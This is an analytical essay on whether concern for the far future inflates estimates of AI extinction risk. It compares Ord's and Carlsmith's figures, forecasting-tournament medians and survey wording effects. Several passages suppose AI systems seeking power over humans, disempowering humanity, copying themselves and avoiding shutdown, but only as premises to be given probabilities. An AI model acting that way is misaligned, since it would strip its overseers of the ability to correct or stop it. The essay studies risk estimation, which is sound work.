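Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and they write that "no scoring rule adequately penalizes" this. But a track record can reveal a habit of never going below 1%. If someone gave 1% to each of 300 independent events, and 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. Detecting a minimum of 0.1% in this way would take about 3,000 events, and a minimum of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000, so track records can't reveal every minimum that matters in this debate.

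Track records on ordinary questions still can't reveal a floor on a forecaster's probabilities that appears only when the stakes are enormous. A forecaster might readily give one in 10,000 for an upset in a local election and refuse to go below 1% for extinction. Detecting this would take hundreds of resolved questions about events as terrible as extinction, and there are none. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that a forecaster's excellent record on elections gives nobody a reason to believe her if she announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

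### Other pressures toward a high number

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who reports zero for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. That penalty applies only to an exact zero, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that an unsure forecaster should report something near the top of her range. If the true probability is one in 10,000, reporting 1%, which is a hundred times too high, worsens the expected score by about 0.0095. Reporting one in a million, which is a hundred times too low, worsens it by about 0.0004. The average penalty for the overestimate is 26 times as large.

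The penalty for the underestimate is large but very rare, which may frighten someone who answers only a few questions. In a note, Narayanan and Kapoor explain more precisely that the score encourages people to report the mean of their range, which can be well above the median. But, as with the five models, the mean is the right number to bet on. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters respond much to a score on questions that nobody will resolve for decades.

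Organisers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. When researchers tested it on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it did as well as ordinary scoring. With so little evidence about AI, however, a forecaster who privately believes the risk is one in a million but expects the others to say 1% would score better by writing 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect medians from earlier tournaments to become anchors. Later forecasts might then cluster without being more accurate, and a published median could hold them down as well as push them up.

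Selection matters more when forecasters get no feedback. If election forecasters were drawn mainly from people who favoured incumbents, a few elections would expose the bias. Forecasters of AI extinction get no such correction, so Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these forecasters' estimates mostly reflect what they believed when they entered the field. They cite a long tournament on existential risk in which few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. But participants who had already weighed the arguments carefully might also have kept their views.

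A stated probability can also signal which group a person belongs to. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist. An estimate of 15% sounds optimistic to people who say 50% but alarmed to sceptics. Anyone who chooses a number partly for the impression it will make is not reporting only their credence. Sceptics who want to look level-headed are similarly tempted to give a low number.

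### Reasons for underestimation and the forecasters' reply

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons for underestimation because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They also find those reasons less persuasive. They write that possible underestimation would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone argued for restrictions on the basis of low estimates. The shock experiments suggest one reason for underestimation that should be considered alongside the upward pressures Narayanan and Kapoor list.

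A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked for policies that would also help if it is high.

Forecasters who defend these estimates reply that even a rough number is clearer than a word like "negligible", and that people can check one another's forecasts on nearer-term questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think AI milestones are worth forecasting and accept that success at this is evidence of skill at similar questions. But a forecaster who is right about how fast AI systems will improve may still be badly wrong about whether those systems will kill anyone.

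The forecasters' most useful suggestion is that people should also say what would change their minds, and by how much. Suppose a critic puts extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. The attack alone then contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

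which is ten times her stated total. She has to revise at least one of the three numbers.

The same check works on high estimates. Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance of extinction and says she would lower it to 1% if the next five years passed without a serious AI accident, which she thinks is 90% likely. The quiet years contribute 0.9 percentage points to her estimate, so the remaining 9.1 must come from the 10% chance of an accident. Her estimates therefore imply that extinction would be 91% likely after such an accident. If she finds that absurd, she may decide that 10% was too high, or that five quiet years should reassure her less than she thought.

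## The estimates longtermists publish for different risks

A rough test of the inflation claim is to compare longtermists' estimates for different extinction risks, some of which scientists can measure. Toby Ord published the fullest set of such estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which defends longtermism.

Ord estimated how likely each danger is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. The figures below come from Aird's (2020) database of such estimates.

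| Danger | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in a billion |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in a million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
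| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks from human activity | 1 in 6 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Every row of Ord's table concerns the loss of humanity's long-term potential, so the stakes are roughly equal throughout. But Ord estimates that the risk from AI is 100 times the risk from nuclear war, 100,000 times the risk from asteroids and 100 million times the risk from exploding stars. His estimates for asteroids and exploding stars are well below 0.1%, so he did not apply a minimum of 1%, or even 0.1%, to every danger of this size.

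This comparison wouldn't reveal inflation that affected all of Ord's estimates equally. If the stakes had led him to make every estimate ten times too high, the ratios between the rows would be the same. A critic could detect that only by comparing the rows with evidence that doesn't depend on Ord's judgment.

For natural risks, such evidence exists. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* counts five mass extinctions in 540 million years, or about one per million centuries. Astronomers have probably found every asteroid more than 10 kilometres across that could threaten us, and none will hit this century. In a 2019 paper that Aird lists, Ord and two colleagues concluded from our own survival that the chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year. At that rate, *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The longer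 record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests a risk below one in a million per year, or 1 in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's total for natural risks. This evidence makes it unlikely that the estimate in the asteroid row is ten times too high.

Ord also lowered his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. He had expected it to be higher than 1 in 1,000, but changed his mind while researching the book. He settled on a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential.

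In a 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gave figures between 33% and 50% for the chance that humanity does not survive AI. A year later, he and Dennis Pamlin put the chance that a supervolcano ends civilisation for good within a century at about 1 in 3 million. These estimates differ by a factor of about a million, even though the same future is at stake in both cases.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none of the risks had changed by that much. He said climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions are no longer heading for the worst scenario and partly because scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He said nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and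 that the picture was mixed for pandemics and AI.

On AI, he worried about the race between large companies but welcomed the attention of governments. He also noted that language models learn a lot about human values from their training text, whereas the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book had learned nothing about them. His raising this point suggests he wasn't looking only for reasons to be alarmed. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, he still puts the total risk at roughly one in six.

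### Inflation where the evidence is thin

A critic can accept all this and reply that stakes inflate an estimate only where the evidence is too weak to constrain it. On this view, Ord's concern for the future can't inflate his estimate of asteroid risk because astronomers count asteroids, but it could inflate his estimate of AI risk because there is no similar count of AI takeovers.

Ord could have given a much lower estimate for AI on the same evidence. He gets 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that we then fail to stay in charge of our future. He notes that the 50% agrees with surveys of AI experts and the public. For the 20%, he cites how hard alignment researchers are finding their work and how little hope they have. That is some evidence of difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the chance is 20%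 or 2%, and with 2% his total for AI would have been 1%.

More data would not settle the matter soon. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend line would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems rather than the future ones people fear.

The table fits the critic's answer quite well. AI, engineered pandemics, and the "other" and "unforeseen" categories account for about 98% of the sum of the separate rows, and these are the dangers we know least about. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised by how high the estimates for the last two were. The "other" category covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. By contrast, *AI existential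 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion.

An unbiased forecaster would also give the highest estimates to the risks with the least evidence. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for 2,000 centuries, which limits how dangerous they can be, but it has no such record with technologies that don't exist yet.

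Nuclear war helps separate the two explanations. Ord said in 2024 that there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. His estimate of what follows a nuclear war is therefore also a guess, and the stakes are the same as for AI. Yet he puts the chance of permanent ruin at 2% after a full-scale nuclear war and at 20% after the arrival of superhuman AI.

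The same admission gives some support to the claim that forecasters refuse to go below a minimum. Three of Ord's estimates are exactly 1 in 1,000, including the one for "other environmental damage", which Aird suspects is too high. Rounding may explain the cluster, since a forecaster who rounds to the nearest power of ten will write 1 in 1,000 for anything between about 0.03% and 0.3%. A commenter on Aird's essay suggested that rounding is also why Ord describes his figures as uncertain by a factor of three, a range Aird found remarkably precise for such a topic.

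Thin evidence can also raise the highest estimate on a list, even if the stakes don't influence any of the estimates. Suppose that ten dangers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 98% chance that at least one danger is estimated at 1%. That danger will top the list, and people who choose to work on it because of its rank will be relying on an overestimate. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. It favours speculative dangers over well-measured ones, because only the speculative ones have errors that large. It doesn't affect someone who studied AI from the start and never compared it with other dangers, although her readers may have chosen her work because her estimate was high.

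### Thorstad on climate change and pandemics

In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog, Thorstad disputes longtermists' risk estimates one danger at a time. On climate change, he argues that Ord reviews the known ways warming could harm people and finds none that would plausibly end humanity's potential, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is unsupported. In 2022, John Halstead, who studied the question from a longtermist point of view, estimated the risk at around 1 in 100,000.

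Ord's defenders reply that existential catastrophe includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so showing that some people would survive does not show that the risk is negligible. They also argue that climate science might be missing something. If the chance of that is 1%, and the chance of existential catastrophe in that case is 10%, the risk is 1 in 1,000. But Halstead could reach his figure by making each of those numbers ten times smaller. In a 2024 talk, Ord moved slightly towards the critics. Much of the danger had come from the chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. That chance was about 1 in 6 when he wrote the book, and it has since fallen.

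Engineered pandemics matter more to the argument because Ord puts their risk at 1 in 30. Thorstad objects that killing everyone with a pathogen would be extraordinarily difficult, since it would have to reach isolated communities and defeat every countermeasure. He adds that Ord offers little argument that anyone would be both able and willing to do this. Biosecurity researchers often reply that they can't publish the most worrying details without helping an attacker. That is a good reason not to publish them, but it means outsiders can't check the estimate.

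Ord's own reasons, in his 2024 talk, were that pathogens escape from laboratories more often than people realise and that biotechnology is spreading to people with less skill, so more people are becoming able to make a weapon. These are reasons to expect worse pandemics, but they are much less help in estimating how likely it is that humanity would never recover from one.

Other people concerned about the long-term future have given much lower figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that biological warfare and terrorism carry an existential risk of 0.00019% per year. At a constant rate, that is about 1 in 5,000 per century, or about 1/175 of Ord's figure. In a reply to Ord, James Fodor (2020) put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over a century and existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%. His AI figure covers only one route to catastrophe, and he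 warned readers not to take either number very seriously. Will Bradshaw disputed some of Fodor's inputs on pandemics, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah proposed substantially higher inputs on AI.

Ord's estimate for pandemics may well be a hundred times too high. That would not show that the value of the future misled him, because Snyder-Beattie, his co-author on natural extinction, was considering the same future when he helped produce the lower estimate. Ord's estimates are also not always the higher ones. Attendees at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction from nuclear war, ten times Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, even though existential catastrophe is the wider category.

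### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Critics have more to examine when a forecaster shows her steps than when she gives only a single number. In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith assigned these probabilities to his six premises.

| By 2070: | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% | 65% |
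| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 5%, and some of those catastrophes would leave people alive. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

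None of the six numbers looks outrageous, but small exaggerations would compound. If concern for the future had led Carlsmith to raise each of the first five by a tenth, for example from 40% to 44%, the overall estimate would have risen from 5.1% to 8.3%, and no reader could have traced the increase to a single step.

In the published reviews of the report, reviewers gave very different probabilities for the same argument. Nate Soares of MIRI put it above 77%, and Daniel Kokotajlo at 65%. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave 3.5%, and Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gave 0.4%. Thorstad gave 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Thorstad is a critic of longtermism, but even the others, who took the long-term future seriously, differed by a factor of almost 200.

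Thorstad's paper on power-seeking suggests why his estimate is so far below the others. An argument that power is useful for many goals shows at most that AI systems will seek some power. The catastrophe requires them to seek it even if that means permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad compares power with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals but which he wouldn't rob a bank to get. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect every living human with tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but not that a much more capable system would never carry one out. Someone who finds the bank robbery comparison convincing will give the fourth and fifth premises tiny probabilities, while someone who expects AI systems to lack human scruples will not, and neither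 judgment requires an opinion about the value of the future.

Superforecasters, who have good records on short-range questions, later considered the same premises, and their estimates also implied a lower risk than Carlsmith's.

Some people who think the risk is high object that multiplying many stages makes any outcome look improbable. The usual mistake is to estimate a later premise without assuming the earlier ones. By the fifth premise, a reader should be imagining a world in which misaligned agents are already seeking power and doing great damage, but she may give the probability that seems right for the actual world. If each of six steps deserves 90% given the earlier ones, the answer is 53%. If she says 70% each time because 90% feels overconfident, she gets 12%. Jenner made this criticism of Bates's survey. He suspected that many respondents stay close to 50% or don't condition enough,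 and that a survey built on a disjunctive model, in which any one of several failures is enough for catastrophe, would not have produced such low results.

A chain may also leave out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's report does not cover catastrophes in which people deliberately use obedient AI systems to seize power, and Aird was unsure whether Ord's 10% estimate includes them.

These are good reasons to distrust the product, but they don't establish that the true figure is higher. Dividing an argument into stages also protects people from being swayed by a vivid story, and a reader who assigns too high a probability at every stage will get an answer that is too high. A downward bias from multiplication could also hide an upward bias from the stakes, so a moderate result such as 5% doesn't prove that the stakes had no influence on a longtermist's estimate.

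A long list of steps does not always give a low number, either. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forum writer went through eleven claims that would give people reason not to expect doom, and got a 37.5% chance of it. This seemed "far too high", so the writer applied corrections for bias, which lowered the reported estimate by a factor of eleven, to 3.38%. A year later, the writer decided that the corrections had been a mistake and reported 17.42%. Most of that fivefold increase came from the change of method, and less of it from new evidence about AI.

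### The spread among people with the same concerns

The table collects individual estimates, most of them from Aird's database, by people who share longtermist or effective altruist concerns. The estimates cover different outcomes, since an AI takeover can leave people alive and an existential catastrophe need not involve AI.

| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
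| Vasco Grilo, commenting on Thorstad's 2025 post | Extinction from any cause within ten years | 1 in 10 million |
| James Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 0.05% |
| William MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe from any cause this century | 1% |
| Rohin Shah, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI working against humans | 5%, later about 9% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | 10% |
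| *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, 2026 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 17.42% |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, unless another catastrophe comes first | 25% |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 50% |

Grilo's figure and Samotsvety's differ by a factor of 2.5 million, partly because the questions differed. Grilo considered literal extinction within one decade, while Samotsvety considered a takeover within almost eight. But a steady risk would be only about eight times as high over eight decades as over one. The difference between takeover and extinction could explain the rest only if roughly one takeover in hundreds of thousands would kill everyone.

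The comparison between MacAskill and Ord is more direct, because both estimated total existential risk over about a century. MacAskill co-wrote *The case for strong longtermism*, so he was almost certainly aware of the stakes. Yet he put the total risk at 1%, while Ord put it at about 17%, with 10% from AI alone. If belief in a vast future determined people's estimates, these two should have been close.

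However, this spread is compatible with moderate inflation. The stakes might have doubled every number in the table, and the estimates would still differ by the same ratios. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had talked to each other or seen each other's figures, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Some also express little confidence in their numbers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in 2019 that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, then added that he had made the figure up and would give different ones if asked again. (His 10% measures lost value, so it isn't strictly a probability of catastrophe.) His admission supports the complaint that nobody has argued for the numbers far more than the complaint that something has inflated them.

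People outside longtermism have also given estimates of 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, gave about 20% in 2023 for a catastrophic outcome, which is broader than extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving the century. His estimate covers all dangers and is for collapse, not extinction. He is also a less clear example of an outsider because he has written about the immense future that life from Earth might have.

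Hinton and Bengio don't base their warnings on 10⁵² future lives, so a person can evidently reach an estimate of 10 or 20% without doing so. But both men fear for people alive today, and those smaller stakes could still have inflated their estimates.

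## Forecasting tournaments, surveys and the wording of questions

Hinton, Bengio and Ord all chose to publish an estimate, and people who do that may differ from those who don't. A tournament partly avoids this problem because all entrants have to answer the same questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, or on existential risk in general.

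### Three per cent and 0.38 per cent

The participants made individual forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both over several months while they discussed the questions in teams. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Nobody could collect a prize after that, so most of the prize money went to other things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* lists persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events on the way to extinction, and correct guesses about what other participants would say. The hope of looking right in 2100 can't have mattered much either. Survival until then is only 1.03 times as probable if the risk is 0.38% as if it is 3%, so it would be weak evidence for the lower estimate.

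These were the median estimates for extinction from AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also gives median estimates of the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100, 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. People sometimes quote these figures as estimates of the risk from AI.

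Participants disagreed much more than the medians show. Half of the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or less, and within that half some answers were millions of times as high as others. The lowest answer above zero was about 1 in 100 billion. Apart from two much lower answers, the 29 AI experts' estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, with no obvious cluster. Among all participants who gave a figure above zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

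The forecasts for 2030 are evidence against the floor claim, which holds that the stakes stop forecasters from going below some minimum probability. Extinction in 2029 would destroy slightly more of the future than extinction in 2099, yet the AI experts' median for 2030 was 1 in 5,000 (0.02%), far below the floors of 1% and 0.1% that critics suspect. Some of the experts may still have had a floor for 2100, but the size of the loss can't explain why they would have one for 2100 and not for 2030.

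The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% but still gave it high priority. The organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers, and both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters gave more to nuclear war only when they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers. They evidently didn't need a higher estimate of AI extinction risk to justify working on it.

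Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war as well. We would expect this correlation if the value of the future inflated some people's estimates of every danger, but also if some people think civilisation is fragile, and the correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Poor discussion may be one reason. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions. Many superforecasters he met took recent progress in AI for another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants remembered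 careless answers, including one forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

### Effective altruists among the experts

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. A critic could therefore suspect that the gap between the groups' forecasts reflects ties to effective altruism more than expertise.

Membership alone could, in principle, produce a gap of that size. In the extreme case, every attendee gives a higher estimate than every non-attendee. Attendees then fill the top 42 of every hundred places among the experts, so the median expert is a non-attendee whose estimate is higher than those of 86% of the other non-attendees. The median superforecaster ranks above only 55% of the non-attendees in that group. If non-attendees in both groups had the same distribution of estimates, with 3% at the 86th percentile and 0.38% at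 the 55th, the medians would exactly match those observed.

To check whether anything like this happened, we would need to compare the answers of attendees and non-attendees within each group, and nobody appears to have published that comparison. The 42% also covers all the experts, and the share may be different among the AI experts. Even a large difference between attendees and others would be ambiguous, since people may go to a meetup because they already worry about AI, which is the selection claim, or start worrying after hearing arguments there. Attendance is also a crude measure of how much a person values the far future, because many effective altruists care mainly about global poverty or farm animals.

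One result doesn't fit the suspicion that the experts were repeating what prominent effective altruists say. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so if the experts had been following Ord, their estimate should have been no higher than his.

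Attrition may matter too, since about 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who are willing to debate human extinction for months are probably unusual in their fields, and one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that those who stayed were more open to unorthodox ideas.

### Who answered zero

A few participants gave extinction a probability of exactly zero. The table counts these answers for the period up to 2100.

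| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear war | 161 | 10 | 8 |
| Natural causes other than disease | 159 | 9 | 6 |

No more than 6% of participants rounded down to zero on any question, and most of those who did were superforecasters. On AI, about one in 15 superforecasters answered zero, compared with one in 75 of the other participants.

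Experts may have given fewer zeros because they thought the risk was higher, since someone whose credence is 3% would not round it down to zero. To test whether experts are reluctant to call extinction negligible, the fair comparison is on a question where almost everyone should have a tiny credence, and extinction from natural causes comes closest. On that question, superforecasters gave six of the nine zeros and made up a little over half of the participants, so the difference nearly disappears. Nine answers are too few to rule out chance either way, but they don't support the idea that experts in particular refuse to write zero.

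Hardly anyone has a credence of exactly zero, so the people who answered zero probably meant something like one in a billion and rounded it down when they reported it. This rounding barely affects the median, because zero and one in a billion both count as low answers. But it makes the geometric mean useless, since that is zero if any answer is zero.

People could give tiny positive numbers, and many did. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million for Carlsmith's argument seems extremely low next to the other reviewers' figures, but it would not have been in the lowest tenth of superforecasters' estimates for extinction from AI.

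### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the researchers first showed ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction as "1-in-X".

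| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Retellings sometimes set the 5% beside the 1 in 30 million, but those are answers about different events.

The researchers changed the form of the answer and the examples that came before it at the same time, and the examples alone might explain the drop. They ranged from a coin toss, at 1 in 2, to the chance that a newborn baby becomes president of the United States, at 1 in 10 million. Both medians lie just beyond that last example. A respondent who had no idea how probable extinction was could have treated the list as a scale, decided that extinction was even less likely than the last example, and given slightly longer odds.

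Asking for odds instead of percentages could also affect estimates, even without examples. People see percentages mostly in weather reports and election forecasts, where the interesting numbers lie between 5 and 95, and they see odds in lotteries. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement observed that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high. Another reader proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the examples from that of the format. One group would answer in percentages after learning that lightning kills 0.0003% of people. A second would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The first group's answers should fall if the examples lower estimates, and the second group's should fall if the odds format does.

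Neither median is a very reliable measure of what these people believe. The fossil record suggests roughly one mass extinction per million centuries. The 1 in 15 million answer is more than ten times lower than the chance of such an event before 2100, and it leaves almost no probability for nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. The 5% answer has the opposite problem, since the same people soon afterwards rated extinction thousands of times less likely. Most of them probably had no settled estimate before they were asked.

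Some polls offer a choice of phrases instead of asking for a number. In a 2023 poll of Americans by Rethink Priorities, 66% thought it "not at all likely" that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 46% said the same for fifty years. Someone who chose that answer might still give a probability of 1% if asked for a percentage.

### High estimates without a longtermist motive

The format effect could explain high estimates without any influence from the value of the future. Suppose someone thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely and has to write a percentage. Writing 0 would imply that it is impossible, and the next whole number is 1. If she feels that 1 is the lowest respectable answer, she may write 2 or 5 to show that she isn't dismissing the question. Her answer is then far above the probability she would have given as odds.

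The public's answers suggest that this also happens to people who are not arguing for a position. Coleman and Caviola (2023), in *How important is the end of humanity?*, also found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. Respondents wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but thought the probability would have to be about 30% before it became the highest priority. People who set the threshold there have not absorbed the argument from astronomical stakes, on which a millionth of one percentage point would be enough. A longtermist's estimate of 5% therefore matches one that ordinary Americans give too.

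Asking for percentages doesn't prevent very small answers, however. The same college graduates gave a median of 0.001% for extinction from AI by 2030. They seem reluctant to go below 1% or 2% only when asked about the longer period.

Experts may be less easily swayed. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, pointed out that most experts in the tournament had formed considered views before it began, and that superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. Both groups gave answers below 0.1% when they thought the question called for them. But nobody repeated the experiment on either group, and the public's answers fell by a factor of 600,000, so experts could be swayed far less than the public and still change their answers substantially. If the AI experts' median fell by a factor of only 100, it would be 0.03%.

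Experts also seem to respond to wording and context. In a large survey, AI researchers' dates for when machines could do every occupation were decades later than their dates for every task, although an occupation is a collection of tasks. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One sceptical reader thought this had pulled the experts' median up towards 5%. A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% thought such material had held people's estimates down, because they took Ord's 10% for the most alarmist position available and didn't want to go beyond it. Both could be right, since the material may have raised some participants' estimates and lowered others'.

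Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. This seriously limits any attempt to detect inflation, because researchers would have to separate a distortion caused by the stakes from other errors of unknown size.

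### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the charity that paid for the project, and by other effective altruists.

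Existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This excludes a future in which AI systems rule over a large and prosperous humanity, which Bostrom's definition would include.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
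| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance is a poor explanation of the gap between their estimates. There was little change among the concerned participants, and the sceptics' arguments accounted for little of it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because of the attention AI had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

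The organisers then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' estimates closer. One of the best they found was whether METR, which evaluates dangerous abilities in AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would, on average, close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Those numbers are consistent, since the finding then contributes 0.01%, a tenth of their total.

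The two sides disagreed mostly about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The two groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The value of the far future does not appear among the main sources of disagreement.

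People can't report an influence they haven't noticed, so it might not appear even if it mattered. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated thinking as one possible reason why so much discussion changed so little. They also found that both groups expected to change their minds if their own peers did, which suggests that social ties play a part. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers in particular have a motive, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. Beth makes the same complaint about self-importance. The researchers would have this motive even if humanity had only another century ahead of it.

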